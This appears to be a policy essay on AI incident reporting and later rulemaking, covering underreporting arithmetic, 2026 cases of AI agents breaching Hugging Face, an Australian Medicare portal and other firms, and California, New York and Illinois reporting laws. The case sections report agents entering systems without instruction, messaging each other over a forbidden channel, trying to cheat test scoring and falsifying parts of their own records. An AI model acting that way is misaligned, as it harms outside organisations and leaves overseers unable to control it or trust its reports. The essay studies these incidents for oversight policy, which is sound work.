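# Incident reporting as the evidence base for later AI rulemaking

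## How incident reports are supposed to lead to rules

AI incident reporting means telling a government agency, a company or a shared database about an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. Each law defines these events, usually called incidents, differently. Examples in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) range from a $25.6 million AI-assisted scam to the accidental deletion of all of a company's code.

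Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had reporting systems of this kind, but AI developers have barely begun to use them. The EU AI Act, a California law and similar laws in New York and Illinois require some developers to report their worst incidents. However, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide were still not covered by any reporting scheme.

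A report can help hold a company to account for a particular harm. Supporters of the recent AI laws also think that, with enough reports to compare, governments should be able to see what tends to go wrong and write later rules that fit the problem.

### Evidence first, rules later

Governments that want to regulate AI have little evidence about a technology that changes quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work. If it waits for conclusive data, it may leave people exposed to serious harm, and a sudden jump in what AI can do might make it impossible to protect them.

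One response is to regulate in two stages. A light early law makes companies produce information, and stricter rules follow where that information shows a need for them. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), and asked three scholars to help the state find an effective approach. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommends a version of two-stage regulation called "evidence-generating policy". Incident reporting is one form of it, alongside public disclosure and access for outside researchers.

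Supporters of incident reporting argue largely that it puts little burden on anyone. A company bears a cost only when something goes wrong, and the agency mostly receives reports, which is cheaper than continuous inspection. Regulators need not list every possible harm in advance, because reports can reveal harms that nobody predicted. Agencies with existing powers over, say, consumer products may be able to act without a new AI law. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a short, narrow list of reportable events and widen it as reports came in. California has done something similar with its data breach law, which legislators have amended several times as new threats appeared.

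The US cybersecurity agency CISA expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years on handling mandatory cyber incident reports. This figure, from the same authors, is slightly at odds with their claim that reporting is cheap for governments, though they think the benefits far exceed the cost. They also concede that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines.

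California passed its law, SB 53, later in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for future policy, and adds that the state still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### The chain from event to rule

Several steps separate an event from a rule, and information about the event can be lost at any of them. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to tidy its databases, and the agent deletes customer records it had no permission to touch.

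An incident can be reported only after someone notices it. A firm may discover the problem weeks later and blame an employee. The detection lag is the time between an event and when someone able to report it notices it. Monitoring software shortens the lag but does not catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Evidence of a single failure may also be split among the model's developer, a cloud provider and the company that built the final product.

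Whoever notices the event must then recognise that it meets the reporting threshold, the legal test for whether it has to be reported. If the firm restores the records from a backup within the hour, it may have suffered only a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has occurred. The difference matters because near misses are much more common than harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the safety incidents on file had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. Excluding near misses therefore loses most of the possible lessons, though an agency that sets no limit can receive more trivial reports than it can handle.

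Next, the firm has to send the report. It may fear a fine, bad publicity or the exposure of trade secrets, and an employee who wants to speak up may fear for their job.

Once the report arrives, analysts have to compare it with others, because one deletion looks like bad luck but twenty by the same model at twenty firms look like a defect. Nobody will see the pattern if the reports go to different offices or describe the same failure in incompatible ways. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement even on whether a report should explain the cause of an incident or only flag it for investigation.

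Finally, a body with the power to make rules has to act. Wei and Heim describe a tradeoff in who should collect the reports. People confide more readily in an agency that cannot punish them, but such an agency cannot regulate either and must persuade another to do so. A regulator can act on what it learns, but it sometimes has a reason not to ask for reports, since a long list of incidents may reflect badly on its own work.

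### How many reports to expect

Simple arithmetic describes the part of the chain that ends with a report:

expected reports = events × chance that someone notices × chance that they judge the event reportable × chance that they report it

Each chance applies only to the events that survived the step before. With invented numbers, take 200 events, of which people notice half. They judge 30% of those reportable and report 40% of what remains:

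200 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 12

Only 6% of the events in this example reach the agency, though no single step looks disastrous. The other 188 are missing for different reasons. If people correctly judge which events meet the legal test, and notice those events as often as others, then 60 of the 200 events meet it. The agency hears of 12 of those, so the underreporting rate, the share of reportable events that go unreported, is 80%. The remaining 140 events fall outside the law, so bringing them in would require a lower threshold rather than stricter enforcement.

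Epidemiologists have long used the same reasoning, which they draw as a pyramid with all infections at the base and official cases at the tip. In an example from *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014), 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care and 55% of those enter the statistics. Dividing 1,000 official cases by each share in turn gives about 3,300 infections. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* applies the method to a real disease, multiplying the count by 1/*x* for each step that a case has probability *x* of passing.

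The backward calculation is accurate only if the chances used in it are accurate. If people in the invented example noticed a tenth of events instead of half, the same 12 reports would point to 1,000 events. Epidemiologists can measure the chances separately, for instance by surveying and testing a sample of the population. Even so, Gibbons and colleagues found that the right correction varied by disease, country, age and sex, which is a reason not to borrow one from another field. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, even data on how much people use the systems does not exist or is not public.

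A single average chance also hides the fact that some kinds of events are more likely to be reported than others. The US government runs the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which anyone can report a health problem that follows a vaccination. According to the official guide to VAERS data, people probably report serious and unexpected problems more often than minor ones such as a sore arm. Suppose that 10 of the 200 invented events are serious and have a 60% chance of reaching the agency, while the other 190 have a 3% chance. The agency would again receive about 12 reports, but about half would concern serious events, which make up only 5% of the total. This bias helps a regulator who mainly wants to hear about serious events, but hinders one who wants to know what typically happens or to spot a danger while its effects are still small.

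The formula leaves out mistaken reports. VAERS accepts reports without judging what caused the problem, and most turn out to be unrelated to the vaccine.

### Why a rise in reports is hard to read

The number of incidents depends on exposure, the amount of use in which they could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. Dividing a count by exposure gives a rate. The table below uses invented numbers to show four ways reports could double from 12 to 24.

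| What changed | Uses | Incidents per use | Share that becomes a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 6% | 12 |
| The system became more harmful | 1 million | 1 in 2,500 | 6% | 24 |
| People used it more | 2 million | 1 in 5,000 | 6% | 24 |
| Reporting improved | 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 12% | 24 |
| It became safer, but use grew faster | 4 million | 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 24 |

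An agency that sees only the last column cannot tell these situations apart, though they call for different responses.

Something like the pattern in the bottom row may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations with US users seeking support included a chatbot encouraging self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failing to discourage them. The number rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, about 1.7 times as many. But the total number of support-seeking conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with these harmful responses fell from 60% to about a third. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news articles, rose sixfold, from 2 to 12.

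These estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to every other company's chatbot. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty, only 59% of runs showed more use and less harm per use. A falling rate also doesn't settle what a government should do, since the number of harmful conversations still grew by more than a million.

Publicity can increase the number of reports even if harm has not increased. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that when more people hear about side effects, more of them report whatever illness follows their own vaccination. Reporting delays, by contrast, make the most recent months appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database and found a mean reporting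 delay of 170 days. They treat a count of zero as "absence of evidence" that a harm occurs, not as proof that it does not.

### Kinds of reporting system

Reporting can be mandatory or voluntary. According to Wei and Heim, mandatory systems generally cover severe harm, while voluntary ones more often collect near misses. Bommasani and colleagues favour a mixture in which developers are required to report and users can choose to. Even when reporting is mandatory, people who expect a fine for an honest account have a reason to keep quiet, so punishing people for what they report can make it harder to learn from incidents. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage to pursue both learning and punishment, and they suggest separate channels for each.

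Reporting systems also differ in who can see the information. A confidential system hides the identity of the person reporting from everyone but the agency, while an anonymous one hides it from the agency too. Public reports let journalists and researchers check the official count, but companies may write them as blandly as possible. Mandatory reporting can still include protections for people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with removing names and non-punitive treatment of people who report.

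The difference between passive and active surveillance probably affects the numbers most. Passive systems, such as VAERS, collect the reports that people choose or are obliged to send in. Active systems search records or samples for events, whether or not anyone reported them. One active system for vaccines in the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, draws on the medical records of about 10 million people a year (*Meningococcal Vaccination*, 2020). Because researchers know how many of those people received a vaccine, they can calculate rates, which VAERS data seldom allow.

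Passive reporting and active follow-up can produce very different rates for the same event. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States* compares several counts of headaches after the same vaccine. Passive reports to VAERS yielded 95 headaches among 665,000 people, or about one in 7,000. Researchers who actively followed 526 military personnel also found 95, which is more than one in six. Someone who took the passive count for the true frequency would have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. The rate also varied within VAERS. A separate analysis of 38,885 civilians found at least 110 headaches, roughly twenty times the rate in the larger group. Headaches are an extreme case, because few people report them and VAERS exists mainly to catch rare, serious reactions.

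Active surveillance costs more and requires records to search. *Active versus passive adverse event reporting after pediatric chiropractic manual therapy* names time and resources as the usual obstacles in health care. For AI, the obvious records are the logs that companies hold of what users asked and what systems did. Searching them raises the privacy problems that Sidhu and colleagues discuss.

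### Four questions to ask of a reporting system

The chain and the formula suggest what to look for in any system that is supposed to inform later rules.

1. What did it miss? The answer should separate events that nobody noticed, events below the threshold, and events that someone knew about and kept quiet.
2. How late did anyone see the problem? Both the detection lag and the time taken to file and analyse reports count here.
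3. Did something distort the count? Growth in use, publicity, a new definition or an incentive to hide events can each change the number of reports while the danger stays the same.
4. What rule followed? If one did, it matters how long it took and whether the reports had anything to do with it, since lawmakers may have been responding to a single disaster that was already in the news.

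## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who found out, and when

Between May and July 2026, AI agents from several companies got into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. US federal guidance of October 2026 calls an agent's action a "control incident" if it is significant, uninstructed and compromises the limits or oversight its operator set. These events were an early test of the new AI reporting laws. For a few of them, enough dates are public to show who noticed, how long they took to notice and whom they told.

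### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend, taken credentials and reached some internal datasets. The company had caught the intrusion itself earlier that week, using AI-assisted monitoring, and had told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.

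The investigators had to review more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team had to switch to an open-weight model running on its own machines.

On July 21 OpenAI said that its own agents had carried out the breach during an internal test of hacking ability. The company had switched off some safeguards for the test and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. In the days that followed, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed what outsiders still needed to know: how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that had taken and whether similar incidents had come before.

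OpenAI answered most of these questions in a technical report in late August. The report dates the intrusion to July 11–13. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. This activity was not part of the Hugging Face break-in, and at first nobody connected the two. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

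By then a week had passed since Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives a similar account from people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it. OpenAI would probably have found the July 19 activity anyway, since its own tool flagged it. It is less clear how soon OpenAI would have understood what had happened at Hugging Face without Hugging Face's own investigation.

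OpenAI had also seen warning signs before the break-in:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after agents had overloaded a shared software service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the software's developer. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

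Someone noticed each event, but its importance was not recognised. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating with each other, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A law requiring companies to report internal near misses might have covered the July 5 episode, but the intrusion began only six days later, which would have left an agency little time to act on a report.

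Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement by July 16. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). California said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let in investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published their findings on August 26 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

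Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. According to early accounts, the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

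METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance. These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. Everything else was out of scope, including:

- the earlier incidents in training, which went back to May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13
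- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended
- how OpenAI had investigated the breach, and whether its planned fixes would help
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- whether they had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

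Because of these limits, METR can support the account of what the agents did in the second week of July, but the dates on which OpenAI noticed problems rest largely on OpenAI's word. The warning in late May came before the agreed period, and the alert on July 19 came after it. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 fell inside it, but it was not METR's role to assess how OpenAI had handled them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. One of the noted cuts concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in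 future affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

The evidence also had smaller flaws. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, which it thinks captured a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record as an experiment. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI models to read most of them, and one model missed a large amount of data for some time before anyone realised.

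The investigation improved because METR could ask OpenAI for more transcripts. On its first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. A government agency would often have far less to work with, since existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena.

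### The Australian Medicare portal

The next breach took much longer to become known. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

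Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems, and that the company began reviewing its records because of the Hugging Face incident. The review covered billions of test and training runs, and OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The company had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

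The government also added delays. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15 and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke publicly about the breach two days later.

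According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI and the Australian government both said there was no evidence that the agent had seen personal records. Albanese also said the agent had written files to a government server, which OpenAI's published account did not confirm. OpenAI disclosed more on this point in its private email to Services Australia, which, as quoted by Information Age, mentioned that the model had created a small test file.

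The 84 days in Novaknown's title run from June 18, the U.S. date, to September 10, the Australian date. With Australian dates for both, the count is 83 days.

### Google, Anthropic and a shared testing firm

In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The exercise involved a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and the model had internet access by mistake. Irregular says it told the affected AI labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google contacted the three companies but didn't publicly confirm the breaches until September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

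Google called the breaches a case of "mistaken identity". It had not disclosed them because it did not regard them as misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google also said that the model had stopped each time once it detected its error. With no legal duty to report, Google applied its own threshold based on why the model had acted, which makes little difference to a company whose systems it has entered.

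An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security problems at Irregular led to similar incidents with other labs' models. Sabin names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the other companies with breaches of this kind. If each of the four labs had reported separately, the common cause might have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's breaches of three outside organisations appear to belong to this group. Its agents were also responsible for 20 visa applications and a false tip to police in Philadelphia. An agent sent the tip in July, but Anthropic detected it only in late September and gave notice in early October.

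### Disclosures after press reports

Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers the company's further disclosure later in September.

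### Late detection and late disclosure

The table sets out the dates in 2026 for each case. Blank cells mark missing dates.

| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Affected party told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | By July 16, by Hugging Face | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10 | September 24 |
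| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | | | September 18 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | | | | | Summer |
| 20 visa applications (Anthropic) | | | | | |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | Early October | |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Earlier in the year | Weeks before the press report | | | By September 7 |
| Six further disclosures (OpenAI) | | | | | September |

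Only four cases have enough dates to calculate a lag. Some dates are known only to part of a month, so the ranges below count "early" as the first ten days and "late" as the 21st onwards.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 10 days, for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
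| Google's three companies | 51–91 days | | 110–140 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | 52–91 days | 1–19 days | |

In the Hugging Face case, nearly all of OpenAI's delay was late detection. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. The nine days are counted from the start of the intrusion, but staff had first seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. Counting from then, OpenAI took about eight weeks to grasp how serious the problem was.

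In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. If it had sent the email on August 12, Services Australia would still have learned of the breach almost eight weeks after it happened. A strict deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can shorten only the time between discovery and notification.

Google's case also combined late detection with late disclosure. Irregular told the labs two to three months after the breaches, and the public learned seven to eight weeks after that. The most important missing date is when Google told the three companies, because a firm that knows about a breach can repair its systems whether or not the public knows. The police tip was mainly a case of late detection, and the German wiki looks like a case of late disclosure, if the employees' account is right.

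Hugging Face was unusual in catching the intruder itself, within about two days. It is an AI company with its own monitoring tools, and the attack on it was large. Services Australia learned of a much less noticeable intrusion from OpenAI's email.

### How many cases came from searching old records

One disclosure can prompt a search that uncovers other incidents. In the clearest example, OpenAI went back through its records after the Hugging Face breach and found a Medicare intrusion that had happened three weeks earlier. But OpenAI was following up its own incident, and it is harder to show that one firm's disclosure led another to search.

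OpenAI's announcement on July 21 may have prompted Irregular to check for other breaches. Irregular contacted the labs within ten days of the announcement, about breaches that in Google's case dated from May. If the announcement did prompt the check, it brought the Gemini breaches and probably several others to light, but the only evidence for this is the timing. The evidence is weaker still for the police tip, which Anthropic detected after two months of news about rogue agents. The victim noticed the Hugging Face breach, and journalists made the German wiki and Gemini cases public. Only one incident is therefore firmly known to have come to light because of news about earlier ones, though the true number could be several times that.

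OpenAI's review was a form of active surveillance, which affects how to interpret incident counts. Counted by publication date, incidents surged in September 2026, when the Medicare, Gemini and German wiki cases and OpenAI's six further disclosures all became public. The cases with a known month all happened between May and July, so at least part of the surge came from companies and reporters looking harder.

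The measured lags are probably too short as well, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. If detection often takes two or three months, some incidents from October 2026 will not be discovered until 2027.

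## California's SB 53 and its copies in New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems that summer. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach because of how the act defines a reportable event. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition.

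### Who has to report, and which events

The duty applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and regularly sending the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

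The full text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
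4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The second and fourth categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

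A separate chapter of the act protects whistleblowers and uses a slightly wider definition, in which property damage from stolen weights is enough.

### What the state receives

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

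The report can be very short. The developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Adding details later is optional. The required contents do not include the cause, the safeguards that failed or how long the developer took to notice the incident.

The act also does not require anyone to warn the victim. After documenting the Medicare portal breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia. If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to California at least two weeks before it told Australia. Australia would have learned of the breach sooner only if California officials had passed the report on.

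Members of the public can also submit reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the state Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, combined summary each year. This summary is the act's main regular link between incident reports and later rules, but it covers only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed and excludes near misses.

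Developers' summaries of internal risks might describe some near misses. But the act lets only staff who need to know see these summaries, and does not list them among the documents that officials may pass to legislators. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so surprising behaviour is likely to appear first during internal use.

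Only the Attorney General can sue for violations, with a maximum penalty of $1 million each. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under this part of the act. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one unreported incident is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

Officials have little power to change the reporting threshold as they learn more. Each year California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services can allow developers to follow an equivalent federal standard, but only the Legislature can add new kinds of incident.

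### The New York and Illinois versions

New York legislators passed their own bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed a complete rewrite. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders strengthened her proposal before she signed the act that December, but agreed to largely align the act with California's language. She signed the amendments making that change on March 27, 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July, less than a week before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

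The table draws mainly on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
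| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

New York's statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 people, the same as California's. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100, which probably comes from the bill before it was amended.

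The shorter deadlines matter less than they seem to, because they all run from what the developer knows rather than from when the incident happened. Illinois has the clearest starting point. Its 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin at discovery, which leaves a developer more room to argue that it is still investigating. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes New York's deadline as running from when a company determines that an incident occurred, which would leave similar room.

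An Illinois incident report has the same four parts as a Californian one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but it goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The larger difference is that Illinois will require an annual independent audit starting in 2028, which neither California nor New York does. Auditors will have access to internal material and must assess whether a company has substantially complied with the act, so they could find incidents that it failed to report.

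New York has more room to fill in details by regulation. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department's new AI office, DIGIT, got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On November 10, the office opened a registration portal for developers. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

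These steps concern staff, registration and enforcement, not which events count as incidents. The department could explain a term such as "loss of control" in its rules, but an agency normally cannot replace a statutory definition.

### Did the Hugging Face breach count?

Arnold and Llerena worked through the shared definition in July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Three of the four categories require actual harm, so they were easy to rule out. Nobody had died or been injured, which excluded both the theft of weights and loss of control. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but under all three laws this counts only if someone is killed or injured. The financial damage was far too small to qualify as a catastrophic risk.

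The remaining category, deception, applies only if several conditions all hold. The first is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls. They had bypassed restrictions, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide anything or had simply used every available means to do well on the test. METR's investigation, published in late August, made deception easier to argue. It found that agents had exchanged messages through a channel they should not have had, and had falsified small parts of some of their own records.

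Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the act as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena say the exception arguably does not apply. Their reading fits the text better, because the act exempts evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

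The last condition is that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet. An agent that can hack without help could do more damage than one that cannot, but most improvements in AI also increase the damage it could do, and this breach fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses. However, the act's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. A state that wanted to require a report could have argued for one, though not easily.

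At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Pho's article in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the state did not intend SB 53 to cover every security incident that involves an AI company. Pho also reports that the act did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems or the takeover of the German wiki.

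Snow gave the office's view 16 days before METR published its evidence about the agents' messages and altered records. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the fourth category. To know whether an incident is reportable, a developer must already know whether a model was being deceptive and what its behaviour implies about catastrophic risk, which an incident report is supposed to help establish.

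### Has anyone filed a report?

No critical safety incident report under SB 53 is publicly known, but one may exist because the reports are confidential. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but that statement does not establish whether OpenAI used California's reporting portal. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

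If the first annual summary contains no incidents, legislators will not be able to tell whether developers had none that qualified, failed to notice them or did not report them. By November the governor's office was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If the act covers none of these, the summary could be empty even if every developer complied fully.

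### Arguments over the narrow threshold

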